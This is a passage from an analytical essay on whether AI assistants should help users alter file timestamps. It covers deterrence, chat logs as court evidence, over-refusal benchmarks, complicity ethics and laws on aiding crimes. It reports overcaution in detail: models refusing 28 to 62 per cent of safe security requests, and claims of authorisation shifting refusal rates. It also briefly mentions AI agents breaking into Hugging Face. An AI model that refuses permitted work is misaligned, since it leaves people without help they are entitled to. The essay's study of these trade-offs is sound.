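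| Help, with a plain statement that presenting a false date as evidence may be a crime | Learns the risk before using the file | Gets the command, but can't easily claim ignorance later |
| Help that keeps the original file and a note of the change | Can restore the old date | Can delete both |

No trial has compared the three. The warning experiments give some support to the second response, because many people changed their minds even though they could easily have gone ahead. A refusal does better only with forgers who would ignore the warning but wouldn't bother to search. There are probably few of them, since anyone who still wants to continue after reading that the plan may be criminal has a reason to spend another minute searching. A refusal with an explanation could combine the two effects. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) summarises earlier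 user studies which found that people generally prefer refusals with reasons and alternatives to bare denials, but this doesn't show which kind deters more people.

Since ExifTool keeps a copy of the original file by default, the assistant would often only need to add a note of the old dates. The note would hardly hinder a forger, who could delete it, though the deletion may itself leave a trace. It is more useful to someone who changes a date honestly and has to explain it a year later, or who changes the wrong file.

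The comparison looks different when the person wants consistency help, because anyone who ignored the warning would gain much more than a bare command.

### The conversation as evidence

The provider's record of the request can end up in court whether the assistant helps or refuses. *Private ChatGPT Conversations Used as Evidence in US Court Cases* (2026), an OECD entry in a public incident monitor, describes such records as increasingly common in American civil and criminal cases.

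The case most similar to one involving a forged date comes from Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears business disputes. According to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Enters the Chat Following CEO’s Bot Debacle* (2026), a company claimed good cause to dismiss a subsidiary's key executives. Its chief executive had consulted ChatGPT about strategy, and the court treated his sessions as evidence that the stated cause was a pretext for taking control. A saved chat in which someone asks to backdate a letter could expose a false account in the same way.

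In *United States v. Heppner*, a fraud case in New York, the defendant argued that legal privilege protected the conversations he had with a chatbot before his indictment. Goodwin's *AI Chatbots, Privilege, and Pitfalls* (2026) reports that Judge Jed Rakoff rejected the claim in February 2026, so prosecutors could use the conversations. The ruling did not decide what the conversations proved.

The prosecution of Jonathan Rinderknecht over the Palisades fire in Los Angeles shows that the meaning of a chat log can be disputed. *Palisades fire defendant was spiraling mentally when blaze ignited, ATF agent testifies* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports investigators' testimony that, minutes after a fire broke out on New Year's Day 2025, he asked ChatGPT whether a person is at fault if their cigarettes start a fire. The defence pointed out that he had never asked how to plan a fire, and the lead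 investigator agreed. The prosecution also used ChatGPT's refusals as evidence. Jurors saw that, months before the fire, it had refused to draw scenes of a city in flames, and that he had cursed at it and tried again, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT pushed back on LA fire suspect’s vision of burning city*.

Los Angeles Times' *Palisades arson case* (2026) reports that the first jury in the Palisades fire case deadlocked in June 2026, with ten of twelve jurors favouring acquittal. IBTimes UK's *Man Who Asked ChatGPT About Cigarette Fire Liability Convicted in Palisades Fire* reports that prosecutors at the retrial relied more on location data and fire experts than on the defendant's anger at the rich, and that the jury convicted him on 20 November. Prosecutors argued that he asked ChatGPT about cigarettes to help build an alibi, though an innocent man might have asked the same question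 out of worry. A request to make a letter look three months older would be much harder to explain, because it describes the backdating.

These records deter a forger only if the forger knows they exist, remembers them while typing and expects someone to read them. Rinderknecht apparently didn't. An investigator testified that he used the Tor browser, which hides online activity, and had installed software to wipe his phones remotely. Yet he used ChatGPT like a diary, according to TechSpot's *Prosecutors used a man's ChatGPT logs* (2026). In Florida, an affidavit reported by ABC17 News alleges that a man charged with two murders asked ChatGPT about putting a person in a dumpster. When it replied that this sounded dangerous, he allegedly asked how anyone would find out.

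Such cases can't show how many people the records deter, because anyone who thought about the log and typed nothing left no evidence. But a forger who worries about the provider's log can avoid it by running `touch` directly or using an open-weight model at home. In the earlier illustration, experts examined only 20 of 1,000 false documents. Even if every examination had led to a chat log, the other 980 forgers would not have been caught that way. The records are probably much more useful once a dispute has reached court than for preventing one.

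A refusal can even weaken this evidence. If the assistant refuses and the tenant then runs `touch` from a manual, the log shows that the tenant wanted a false date but not that the tenant made one. If the assistant supplies the command or runs it, the log also shows which date the tenant chose and when. The same kind of record can help an honest user. The wedding photographer's conversation from the evening after the ceremony would show that the photographer gave the clock error as the reason for the change long before anyone questioned the pictures. A forger could type the same explanation, though, so a court would still want to see the camera.

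## What does refusal cost people with ordinary reasons?

An assistant that refuses to change a file's date also turns away people who don't mean to deceive anyone. Some of them lose a minute, while others give up or damage their files trying to do it themselves.

### Why people change file dates

The clocks in phones and cameras are often wrong. An online exiftool tutorial describes a video shot on 5 August 2021 with an iPhone whose clock was set to 1 November 2019 after a factory reset. A single command moves all seven of the video's embedded date fields forward by 21 months and 4 days. Travellers who forget to change a camera's time zone need the same kind of correction, usually by a few hours.

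Even after this careful correction, one of the seven fields may still be wrong. It records local time with its offset from Universal Time, and the command leaves that offset at one hour. The computer in the tutorial was two hours ahead of Universal Time that week, so if the phone was in the same place, the corrected video has winter time on an August evening. An owner who asked an assistant to fix this would have nothing to hide and would only want the file's times to be consistent.

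The date in the file of a scanned family photograph may be the date of the scan, decades after the picture was taken. The family may know only that it shows a christening in 1974. Harvey explains in the ExifTool FAQ that XMP, a metadata format that many photo programs read, accepts a year alone, while EXIF, the format that cameras use, normally needs a full date and time, down to the second. If the family's album program reads only EXIF, they have to invent a month, day and time to get the picture in the right place.

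Exports and backups can lose dates altogether. Sometimes the file name still contains the date, as in `IMG_20110927_103000.jpg`. ExifTool can copy it into the picture's embedded dates, and can do this for a whole folder at once. An archive can similarly use its catalogue to date scanned items.

Other people want to remove dates and locations for safety, for example before posting a picture taken at a new address they are hiding from a violent former partner. Harvey warns that searching for location data in the usual part of a photograph may miss a copy elsewhere in the file. A missed copy could harm someone in hiding much more than a wrong date would harm a photographer.

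Programmers change file dates because their tools act on them. The program `make`, which builds software, compares files' modified times to determine what to rebuild. Some projects give every file in a release the same fixed date, so that anyone who repeats the build gets an identical package and can check that nobody tampered with the release.

Teachers of digital forensics also need files with false dates. Vanini, Gruber and colleagues had students falsify the order of events on a computer, and a teacher who wants a class to detect such a forgery has to make one first. The teacher's request to an assistant may be worded almost exactly like a forger's.

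### How common are honest requests?

View counts on popular question-and-answer pages about changing the date of a file or Git commit give a rough measure of demand, but a poor measure of what share of the people who ask an assistant are honest. The counts don't distinguish forgers from photographers, and they count someone who returns five times as five visits. The people who ask an assistant may also differ from those who read such pages, since anyone who can follow a page of commands has less need of help.

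One of the 33 questions in the ExifTool FAQ comes from people who edited a picture, found that its date had changed to today's, and wanted the true date back. The problem was evidently common enough for Harvey to publish an answer.

Some of the best evidence comes from security software that looks for forged file dates. Elastic, a search and security software company, publishes the rules its products use to detect suspicious activity. Its rule *Timestomping using Touch Command* raises an alert when `touch` runs with an option for choosing a time, unless the command matches one of the rule's exceptions. Version 103 of the rule had three exceptions, and version 110 has about sixty.

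Most of the exceptions are for particular programs and scripts, including the installation scripts of Debian and Red Hat packages, build tools such as `make` and Bazel, software that prepares Linux to start, log managers and a mail server. These programs set timestamps with the same options that an intruder would use, so the rule has to distinguish them by which program ran the command or which file it was run on.

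The growth is partly because version 103 ignored the administrator's account, which is usually used to install software, while the newer rule covers every account. Elastic also warns that people who organise or back up their files can set off the alert. Elastic drafted that guidance with generative AI and then reviewed it, so the warning deserves less weight than the exceptions, which were presumably added because of real false alarms.

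The rule suggests that most timestamp changes on monitored computers are routine, but it doesn't give a percentage, because each exception covers a kind of command that may run once a year or a thousand times a day. Installers also change timestamps without asking an assistant for help, so the share of honest people among those who do ask could be higher or lower than the share of `touch` commands run for honest reasons. Because there are so many ordinary reasons to change a file's date, honest people are likely a large majority of those who ask.

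Developers could use even a rough estimate of how often people have legitimate reasons to change file dates. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging a security request by five properties: how often legitimate users can be expected to make it, its contribution to an attack, the risk of that attack, its value to defenders and its technical complexity. A request to change a date would score high on the first property and very low on complexity. Far fewer people have a legitimate reason to hide the change from an examiner, and most of them teach or test forensics.

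### How often do assistants refuse harmless requests?

Systematic tests of over-refusal go back to XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2023. It has 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill (that is, stop) a Python process. In 2024, Cui and colleagues published OR-Bench, a much larger set of prompts written by language models. Both are now mainly of historical interest because the models they first tested are long out of date.

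*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) used real requests instead. Students had typed 2,390 prompts while defending computers against professional attackers in an American competition, so every request was legitimate. The models refused 12.2 per cent overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 per cent, GPT-4o 10.2 per cent and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6 per cent. These figures count vague, unhelpful answers as refusals, so the rates for flat refusals alone would be lower. The models also date from 2024.

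Wording made a large difference. The models refused 30.5 per cent of prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2 per cent of the rest. They refused no prompts in log analysis, the category closest to ordinary work with dates. If the pattern extends to metadata, a wedding photographer who asks to shift a capture time is unlikely to be refused, but a forensics teacher who uses the word "timestomping" may be refused more often.

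*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on both safe and risky requests. For each of 430 software vulnerabilities, the researchers asked each model to find and explain the flaw, demonstrate that it exists, and turn it into a working attack. Three security experts rated how much each demonstration would help an attacker. The researchers counted all 430 explanations and the 157 less risky demonstrations as safe, and everything else as risky.

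Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. They also refused between 28 and 62 per cent of the safe requests. The three open-weight models refused hardly any requests, risky or safe.

The range from 28 to 62 per cent covers two different kinds of caution. GPT-6 Astra, at the low end, refused only five of the 430 requests for explanations, and nearly all its other refusals of safe requests were of demonstrations. It behaved as though its developer had chosen to allow explanations of a flaw but not demonstrations, while the experts also considered some demonstrations safe. Claude Opus 5.5, at the high end, must have refused about half of the requests for explanations as well, since it answered only 37.6 per cent of safe requests and provided no demonstrations. The experts' ratings are also a matter of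 judgment. When two of them rated the same demonstration, they agreed on whether it was safe about 82 per cent of the time.

Nearly all the closed models' refusals came from the companies' content filters, not from the models. Some filters pass the user to another model. When one stops Opus 5.5, for example, the older Opus 5 can take over. Saebo and colleagues ended the test when a filter stopped the first model and recorded a refusal, but an ordinary user might still have got an answer. The figures therefore probably overstate how often people get no answer.

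Security filters can also stop work outside security tests. In *GlobeBench* (2026), which measures how well models simulate environments in text, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 41 per cent of the items and Claude Fable 5.1 nearly as many. Almost every refusal came with a notice about prohibited cyber content. The earlier Opus 5 and Fable 5 had refused 64 and 80 per cent. The newer models' lower rates look like an improvement, though refusal rates alone don't show how many of the items were harmless.

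A high refusal rate doesn't mean that a model refuses the right requests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener and Brkić, 2026) tested 19 models on the same 141 biology research prompts, ranging from harmless to risky, and found refusal rates from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent. Grok 4.20 was best at telling the risky prompts from the rest, but had only the seventh-highest refusal rate.

None of these tests has a category for file dates or other metadata, so the over-refusal rate for the photographer's request has not been measured. It is probably well below the rates for software vulnerabilities. A request to correct a date uses none of the vocabulary of an attack, and most assistants will probably answer it. The harm from refusal here is partly hypothetical, but it would become real if developers adopted a rule against helping people change dates.

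### How people receive refusals and partial answers

People dislike flat refusals most. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues asked 480 Americans to play people with good or bad motives, read an assistant's reply to their request, and rate it. The replies ranged from a flat refusal to full help. Refusals that gave a reason or offered a related topic were rated somewhat better than flat ones. Among the replies that withheld something, people rated a partial answer best, one that gave general information but no details to act on. It reduced satisfaction and other positive ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

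The participants were playing a role and didn't have to use the reply to finish a task. Zheng and colleagues defined a partial answer as one that is deliberately vague and doesn't admit to leaving anything out. If an assistant told the wedding photographer only that photographs contain several dates and that various programs can edit them, the photographer might feel well treated but still have several hundred pictures with the wrong time. If the assistant openly said what it was withholding, the photographer could look for it elsewhere, but the study didn't test this.

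Participants also liked full help best when playing someone with a bad motive. Ratings like these measure how a refusal feels to the person who receives it, not whether the assistant was right to refuse.

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people each rated 18 replies. They preferred correct answers, but they were more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate. An explanation made refusals more acceptable only when refusals were rare. The system refused because it lacked reliable information, so the results may not carry over to an assistant that suspects the user of fraud. If they do, a cautious assistant could lose its users to one that answers everything and is sometimes wrong. That would be bad for anyone about to edit the only copy of a picture, because wrong instructions could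 ruin it.

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 72 per cent of GPT-4o's 144 unexplained refusals had identical wording, an apology followed by a statement that it couldn't assist. Newer models vary their refusals more and tend to give a reason. That should make a refusal easier to accept, but the user's file still has the wrong date.

### Who bears the cost

The loss from the same refusal depends on the person's next best source.

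| Who asks | Likely next step | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| System administrator | Opens the manual | Seconds |
| Wedding photographer | Searches for the command | A few minutes |
| Someone scanning family pictures who has never used a terminal | Copies a command without understanding it | The task, or details stored in the files |
| Someone hiding a new address | Posts the picture after an incomplete clean-up | Their safety |
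| Forensics teacher | Tries an open-weight model | Preparation time |

The damage in the third row is easy to do, as several examples in ExifTool's FAQ show. Deleting metadata from a raw file, the unprocessed data that better cameras save, can remove information that software needs to display the picture. Changing the recorded camera model can also make a raw file impossible to view. If other software has already damaged the notes that a camera's maker stores in a file, saving the picture without the proper correction can permanently lose some of them. ExifTool's automatic copies protect people who keep them, but `touch` overwrites the old time without saving it.

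An assistant can also give a novice a damaging command, so a refusal isn't always worse than an answer. But the assistant can suggest working on a copy, which a novice who pastes a command from a forum may not think to do.

Refusal can take far more time from some people than from others. Suppose, as an invented example, that an assistant refuses 1,000 honest people. If 950 of them find the command in two minutes and the other 50 spend three hours on it, the first group loses about 32 hours in total and the second loses 150. One person in twenty accounts for more than four fifths of the lost time, not counting any spoiled pictures.

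A refusal can delay experts by more than seconds when the work is complicated. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Saebo and colleagues write that leading assistants refused to do critical work on the company's defence, and that the company switched to open-weight models on its own machines. Few people outside such a company could have made that switch.

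### Asking a question instead

Those who favour caution can reply that each refusal does little harm, because a photographer can turn to the same free tools as a forger. A critic therefore can't easily claim that refusing is both useless against forgers and a serious burden on honest users. When a competent user wants only a command, a refusal does little to hinder either forgery or honest work. It hinders both more when the user is a novice, because novices have the most trouble managing without help.

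The cautious side's better argument is that the assistant can ask what the new date is for instead of refusing. The photographer types "the camera clock was two hours fast" and gets the command. If answering took each of the 1,000 people in the invented example ten seconds, they would lose less than three hours in total, compared with about 180 hours if the assistant refused. The answer also helps the assistant choose the right date to change.

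A forger can give the same answer, but has to tell a specific lie to do so. That might make an undecided person hesitate, though no one has measured this effect for file dates. Zheng and colleagues didn't include a clarifying question among their replies, but the people interviewed about refusals in mental health conversations wanted a chance to explain themselves.

Explaining a request can make refusal more likely, however. In the competition prompts, the models refused 21.8 per cent of requests in which students mentioned that they were authorised or taking part in a contest, and 11.6 per cent of the others. When Campbell and colleagues removed those statements from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7 per cent, so harder tasks probably don't explain most of the difference. They suspect that models have learned to associate claims of permission with attempts to trick them.

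Newer models react less predictably. On a smaller set of 50 vulnerabilities, Saebo and colleagues began requests with a claim that the user was working on a lab assignment. With that claim, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37 per cent of safe requests, down from 53 per cent. GPT-5.6 Terra became more permissive, refusing 21 per cent of risky requests, down from 55 per cent. GPT-6.1 Sol hardly changed. Asking about purpose is a small burden on honest people only if a truthful answer doesn't make the assistant less willing to help. The assistant can't ask at all if a content filter stops the request before the model replies.

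Some honest people also have good reason not to explain their request. Someone removing the location from a picture because of a violent former partner may not want to type that into a company's records, which a court could later order the company to disclose. An assistant that asked everybody for a reason would force this person to either reveal the real one or make one up.

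## Does it matter that the same help is available elsewhere?

Some users volunteer a dishonest purpose. Someone might ask for the `touch` command and add that a contract has to look three months older because a court will see it. Declining may seem pointless, since the command is in the manual. Philosophers had debated the defence "If I refuse, someone else will do it" for decades, mostly in relation to weapons research, before anyone could apply it to a chatbot.

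Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. If the assistant refuses, the user will get help from another source.
2. That help will serve the deception as well and as soon.
3. So refusing prevents no harm.
4. Helping with a wrong is itself wrong only if it makes the harm likelier or worse.
5. So the assistant does nothing wrong by helping.

Premises 1 and 2 are factual claims. Both hold only if the assistant's help adds nothing to what is available elsewhere and nobody gives up after a refusal. Premise 2 is nearly true for a bare command and a user who can search the web, but it is usually false for consistency help. A user may also find a substitute too late, for example if the hearing is the next morning, or never find one because they don't know what to search for.

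Even if it is close to the truth that the assistant adds nothing, a small effect remains. In a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) on mistakes in moral mathematics, Derek Parfit warned against ignoring very small chances. A one-in-a-million risk that a component of a nuclear power station fails on a given day sounds negligible, but with many components and many days, a failure will probably happen. An assistant likewise gives much the same answer to a great many people. The invented uplift of 0.012 for a bare command is next to nothing for one tenant, but over 10,000 forgers it means 120 more successful deceptions. Helping honest users may still justify that harm.

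Premise 4 is a moral claim, and people can reject it even if the facts are exactly as the argument requires.

### A job in a weapons laboratory

The best-known test case comes from Bernard Williams, in his half of Smart and Williams' *Utilitarianism* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor, he can't find work, and his wife's job is putting a strain on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such research. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the job will otherwise go to a rival who would pursue the research more zealously.

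Williams thought that a utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences for everyone's welfare, must tell George to take the job and must find the answer obvious. He doubted that it was obvious, and suggested that many people would wonder whether it was right at all. If only outcomes count, George is as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does himself, a doctrine Williams called negative responsibility. It rules out the ordinary idea that people are especially responsible for their own acts. If George declines and someone else does the harm, his refusal gives that person an opportunity but doesn't make them act, because they act on their own intentions.

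Williams thought a utilitarian couldn't justify George's refusal by counting his guilt or the example he sets. If taking the job produces the best outcome, guilt about it is irrational by the utilitarian's own standard and can't weigh much. George is also not in a public enough position to set an example, and other chemists have probably made up their minds already. An assistant with millions of users is in a more public position, and a prompt, cheerful answer might suggest to some of them that backdating is normal, though nobody seems to have measured this.

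George's rival would do more harm than he would, so George would reduce the harm by taking the job. The manual for `touch` is a little like the rival, because it gives the command without the warning that an assistant could add. For consistency help, the substitute is usually less capable than the assistant, so the older chemist's argument does not apply there.

Williams's own objection rests on integrity, the connection between a person's actions and the commitments they live by. It is doubtful that a program has such commitments, but the people who decide how it answers certainly do, and the objection may apply to them.

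### If every helper reasons the same way

Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, distinguished the excuse that one act makes too little difference to matter from the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. He observed that most people are reluctant to take the second excuse seriously, yet it is very hard to rebut for anyone who thinks that consequences decide what we should do.

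Glover's best-known example concerns effects too small to notice. A hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week they have qualms, so each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, but the villagers go as hungry as before. Under Glover's principle of divisibility, if it takes a hundred such acts to cause a noticeable harm, each act counts as a hundredth of that harm.

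This argument applies to the bandits, who each take some beans, but not to an assistant whose user was certain to find the command anyway, because that assistant has added nothing that could be divided. Its refusal would matter only if the user couldn't get the command from any other source.

How often one assistant's refusal stops a forger depends on what the other sources do. Suppose a forger wants help that only ten assistants can give, and is willing to try all ten. If each refuses half the time, independently of the others, the chance that the other nine all refuse is (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 512, so one assistant's refusal almost never stops the forger. If each refuses 90 per cent of the time, the chance rises to about 39 per cent. If all ten developers allow the help because the forger can go elsewhere, the forger always gets it. Each developer would then be right that its own refusal would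 change nothing, but only because the other nine had used the same reasoning.

Parfit thought that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, and that it is therefore a mistake to look only at the effects of each act. In one of his examples, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shot made a difference to whether he died, but it is absurd to conclude that neither shooter did wrong.

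This is a strong point for the ten assistants, since the forger would have failed if all ten had refused. It is much weaker for a bare command, because `touch` and its manual would still be on the forger's computer even if every assistant refused. The assistants also differ from the shooters in that both shooters fired, while nine of the assistants were never asked and did nothing. Condemning all ten therefore means judging how each was set up to respond rather than what each did. That seems fair, since developers settle in advance how an assistant will respond to a kind of request.

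Williams's co-author, J. J. C. Smart, would have objected to this argument. He thought it irrelevant to ask what would happen if everybody did the same, because some people will and some won't, and a person should act on what the others are actually going to do. Smart called it "rule worship" to keep to a generally useful rule when breaking it would do more good. On this view, a developer whose nine competitors all help forgers can't justify refusing by saying that universal refusal would be better.

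A developer could still justify refusing if its example influenced the other nine. Glover thought such effects were real, and wrote that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". One developer's refusal might make the next one's easier, but it might also just move forgers to a competitor that gives no warnings.

Glover's essay ends with the worry that if people accepted the no-difference argument, they would use bad versions of it to excuse terrible behaviour, because almost anyone can persuade themselves that somebody else would have done it. According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of course notes on the essay, the proposed solution is to keep the argument among a small number of people. A company that sells an assistant can hardly do that, because users can find out how it responds by asking, and several developers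 publish their rules.

### Taking part without making a difference

The objections so far keep premise 4 and point to effects that the simple argument leaves out. Another objection is that effects aren't all that matters. An earlier version of the same notes, Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), gives the objection that a person can wrong others by acting unfairly even if it does them no harm.

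The philosopher Christopher Kutz developed the thought into a theory in *Complicity* (2000). One of his main examples is the firebombing of Dresden in February 1945, which involved so many aircraft that the city would have burned just the same without any one of them. Kutz still held each crew member accountable for the destruction, because each intentionally took part in it. His account bases accountability on the intention to do one's part in something that people are doing together, and that intention is the same whether or not a replacement was available.

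In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue that a helper's blame depends on how bad the main wrong is, how much the help contributes to it, how freely and knowingly the helper gave it, and how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose. A helper who dislikes the plan but knowingly contributes to it is still complicit, though less so than one who wants it to succeed. They measure contribution partly by how central the help could have been to the wrong, so a helper is less to blame, but not blameless, when anyone could have supplied the same help. They also accept that complicity can be justified on balance, for example when an aid agency keeps working in a refugee camp controlled by killers because the refugees would otherwise starve.

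A consequentialist will object that refusing to help protects nobody if the court receives the same false contract anyway, and may only preserve the refuser's good opinion of themselves. Williams discussed this objection as the charge of "self-indulgent squeamishness". He replied that it proves less than it seems to, because it depends on people treating their sense of wrongdoing as merely an unpleasant feeling, which they will do only if they are already utilitarians.

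The consequentialist has a better reply, which explains why people condemn complicity without conceding that it is wrong in itself. Someone who profits from helping has a motive to overestimate how easily the customer could have gone elsewhere. A habit of refusing to help wrongdoers guards against that bias, so it does good overall even if a particular refusal does none. This explains much of what Kutz, Lepora and Goodin have in mind, but it can't explain the judgment that a helper did wrong even when the customer would certainly have found the same help elsewhere and the helper knew it. Anyone who still feels sure that this helper did wrong has a reason to reject premise 4. Others can probably keep it.

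### The same command for two people

The same command works for a user who asks only how to set a file's modified time to 3 March and for one who also explains that the file is a contract signed in June, which a court has to believe was signed in March.

For a consequentialist, the help may add the same amount to each forger's chance of success in both cases, but the proportion of forgers differs. Suppose that 2 per cent of the people who send the bare request are forgers, that everyone who sends the longer one is telling the truth about the contract, and that a bare command adds the invented 0.012 to a forger's chance of success. Answering 100,000 bare requests then adds 24 deceptions and helps 98,000 honest people, while answering 100,000 of the longer ones adds 1,200 deceptions and helps no honest people. Both numbers of deceptions are small because free tools are available, but answering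 the longer requests still has no benefit to weigh against the harm, so even a small harm is a reason to refuse.

A consequentialist should still answer the user with the contract if a warning would put off more such people than a refusal.

On the complicity accounts, helping with the bare request is innocent because the helper has no wrong to take part in. Knowing that some unidentified users are forgers does not make it a knowing contributor to this user's forgery. In the contract case, the helper knows the plan before answering. By Lepora and Goodin's factors, the wrong is grave and the helper is fully informed, but its contribution is very small. It would therefore deserve some blame, but much less than if it went through the contract, the covering email and the invoice to make their dates agree. Kutz's account is harder to apply, because a helper that answers every question might claim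 that it intends only to answer questions and not to deceive a court, much as people who sold sugar to bootleggers have claimed in court that they intended only to sell sugar.

The two approaches agree about most requests about file dates. They disagree about a helper who would answer the user with the contract in order to add a warning. A consequentialist could approve of this, while a strict complicity theorist would treat it as taking part, even if for a good reason.

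### When a false date is a crime

The user with the contract may commit an offence before anybody sees the file. Section 1519 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to knowingly alter or falsify a record in order to impede or influence a federal investigation or the administration of a federal matter. This applies even if the investigation or matter has not begun, as long as the person acts in contemplation of it.

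Section 1519 covers matters within the jurisdiction of a federal department or agency, and bankruptcy cases. It would not normally cover a tenant's letter to a landlord or a contract dispute between two private companies in a state court. State law covers some of what it leaves out. California's penal code makes it a felony to prepare a false or "ante-dated" document in order to produce it as genuine at a trial, and a separate felony to offer one in evidence.

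Under England's Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981, a document is false if it claims to have been made on a date when it wasn't. The Act also covers information stored electronically. Making a false document is forgery only if the maker intends somebody to accept it as genuine and act on it to their own or someone else's disadvantage. Using such a document in a court case can also amount to perverting the course of justice.

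These offences depend on intent, so the wedding photographer who alters several hundred records commits none of them. A person who alters a record with the required intent has usually committed the offence, even if the first reader sees that the record is false.

### Sugar, yeast and morphine

American courts worked out much of the law on people who supply the means for a crime in cases about bootleggers and drug dealers. The leading case involved goods as ordinary as `touch`.

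The defendants in the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Falcone* (1940) sold sugar, yeast and cans around Utica, New York, where 22 illegal stills were operating. Some of them evidently knew what their customers were doing. One was overheard refusing a distiller credit because "your business is too risky". A jury convicted five sellers of conspiracy along with sixteen people who ran stills, but an appeal court threw out the sellers' convictions. The Supreme Court agreed, because the evidence showed at most that the sellers knew the buyers would distil spirits, not that they knew of a conspiracy to do it. Prosecutors had not charged the sellers with aiding the distilling itself, so the Court did not rule on whether the sales would have amounted to that crime.

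Three years later, in *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a mail-order drug company. The company had sold morphine to Dr John Tate, who practised in a South Carolina town of about 2,000 people. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. Between November 1937 and January 1940 Tate bought 79,000 half-grain tablets, more than 170 times that rate. The company offered discounts of 50 per cent on narcotics and had at one time listed tablets in lots of 5,000. The Bureau of Narcotics had warned the company in 1936 that convicted doctors were using it as a source, but it kept selling. When Tate once ordered 1,100 tablets on one form, the company sent 1,000, told him to reorder the rest separately, and attached a red sticker suggesting that he stock up while the discounts lasted.

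The Court gave two reasons for treating morphine differently from sugar. First, a seller can infer more about someone who buys a restricted product, since private buyers of machine guns are mostly gangsters, while people who buy hunting rifles mostly hunt. Facts that would only be suspicious in a sugar sale can therefore prove knowledge in a morphine sale. Second, the company had encouraged the purchases and had a "stake in the venture", so a jury could infer that it not only knew of Tate's business but meant it to succeed. In a footnote, the Court left considerable room for acquitting sellers who make single or casual sales, or even a longer run of them, knowing the buyer's purpose but doing nothing to encourage it.

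Direct Sales lost even though doctors could order narcotics from more than 1,350 other wholesalers. The Court cited that figure against the company, because about 27 per cent of the 204 convicted doctors had been its customers. Tate could have bought from another wholesaler, though perhaps not at that price or in those quantities.

A `touch` command is like the sugar in that nobody restricts it and a request for it reveals almost nothing about the person asking. But the user with the contract has described the plan. Even so, a person who answered once, without encouraging the plan or profiting from it, might fall within the latitude the footnote allows, at least on a charge of conspiracy. Someone who went on to suggest other dates to alter would look more like the company that encouraged its buyers with red stickers.

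### Services open to everyone

Sugar merchants knew some of their customers, but the companies in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) had hundreds of millions of users. Relatives of a man killed in the 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter and other social media companies for helping the Islamic State, which had used their platforms. The statute covered anyone who aids terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The Court unanimously ruled for the companies. Jones Day's *US Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Liability Under Antiterrorism Act* (2023) quotes the Court's requirement of "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong. The companies were not liable merely because they were generally aware that terrorists were among the users of a service open to anyone.

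Tomaszewski, writing for the Charity & Security Network, points to the sliding scale in the opinion. Courts weigh knowledge and assistance together, so the less help a defendant gave, the more they must have known to be liable. The scale fits the four kinds of help with file dates fairly well. A bare command is slight assistance, so only clear knowledge of the plan could make it culpable. Help in making several records agree is more substantial, so less knowledge might be enough. Although the case was about terrorism, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *The Twitter decision is about more than the internet* argues that the court's reasoning could shape aiding and abetting claims under any statute that doesn't define the term.

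In March 2026 the Court went further in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music*. Ochoa (2026) sets out the facts in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*. Over two years, record companies sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices alleging copyright infringement by its subscribers. Cox cut off 32 subscribers for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

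All nine justices sided with Cox. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a service provider is liable for users' infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A plaintiff can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or that it tailored the service to infringement, meaning that the service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing that users infringe is not enough by itself. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed with the result but would have kept a broader rule against aiding and abetting, under which a court could sometimes infer intent from a defendant's knowledge that the wrong was substantially certain to follow.

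Ochoa criticises the majority for ignoring the difference between a product and a service. A company that sells a video recorder has no further contact with the buyers and can't know which of them will break the law, whereas a service provider has a continuing relationship with its users and may learn what a particular user is doing. By that distinction, `touch` is a product and an assistant is a service.

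Taken literally, the majority's test favours developers, because a general-purpose assistant has many lawful uses and nobody markets one for backdating contracts. But the test applies to the service as a whole, and an assistant can also write an answer for one particular forgery, with the names of the files and the dates that have to match. That answer is tailored in the everyday sense of the word. It is unclear whether a court would judge the service or the answer. *Cox* also concerned copyright, so it doesn't settle how courts would treat help with fraud.

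### Assisting a crime in English law

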